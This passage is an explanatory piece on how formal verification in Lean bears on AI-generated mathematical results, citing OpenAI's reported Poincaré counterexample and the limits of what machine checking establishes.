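One success does not show how reliable the model is at each step, or even how often it finds a proof. A low success rate can be enough when Lean checks the attempts, because Lean would identify one valid proof among thousands of failures. The same rate would be nearly useless to someone who could not tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

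The check also covers only what someone has stated in Lean's language. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that people still have to check what that formal statement says. In December, OpenAI released work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers make broader claims that this proof does not establish, including that there are infinitely many such counterexamples.

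When no formal check is available, people have to judge the argument themselves. OpenAI announced a result in quantum physics alongside the local smoothing proof, and 杨 reports that experts, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing it when the Lean checks of the other results were complete. Most open-ended work is harder to check than a proof or a physics result. A program can confirm the arithmetic in a business plan, but not that customers will behave as the plan assumes. More attempts or more votes will not reliably remove a wrong assumption if nobody can recognise it in time.
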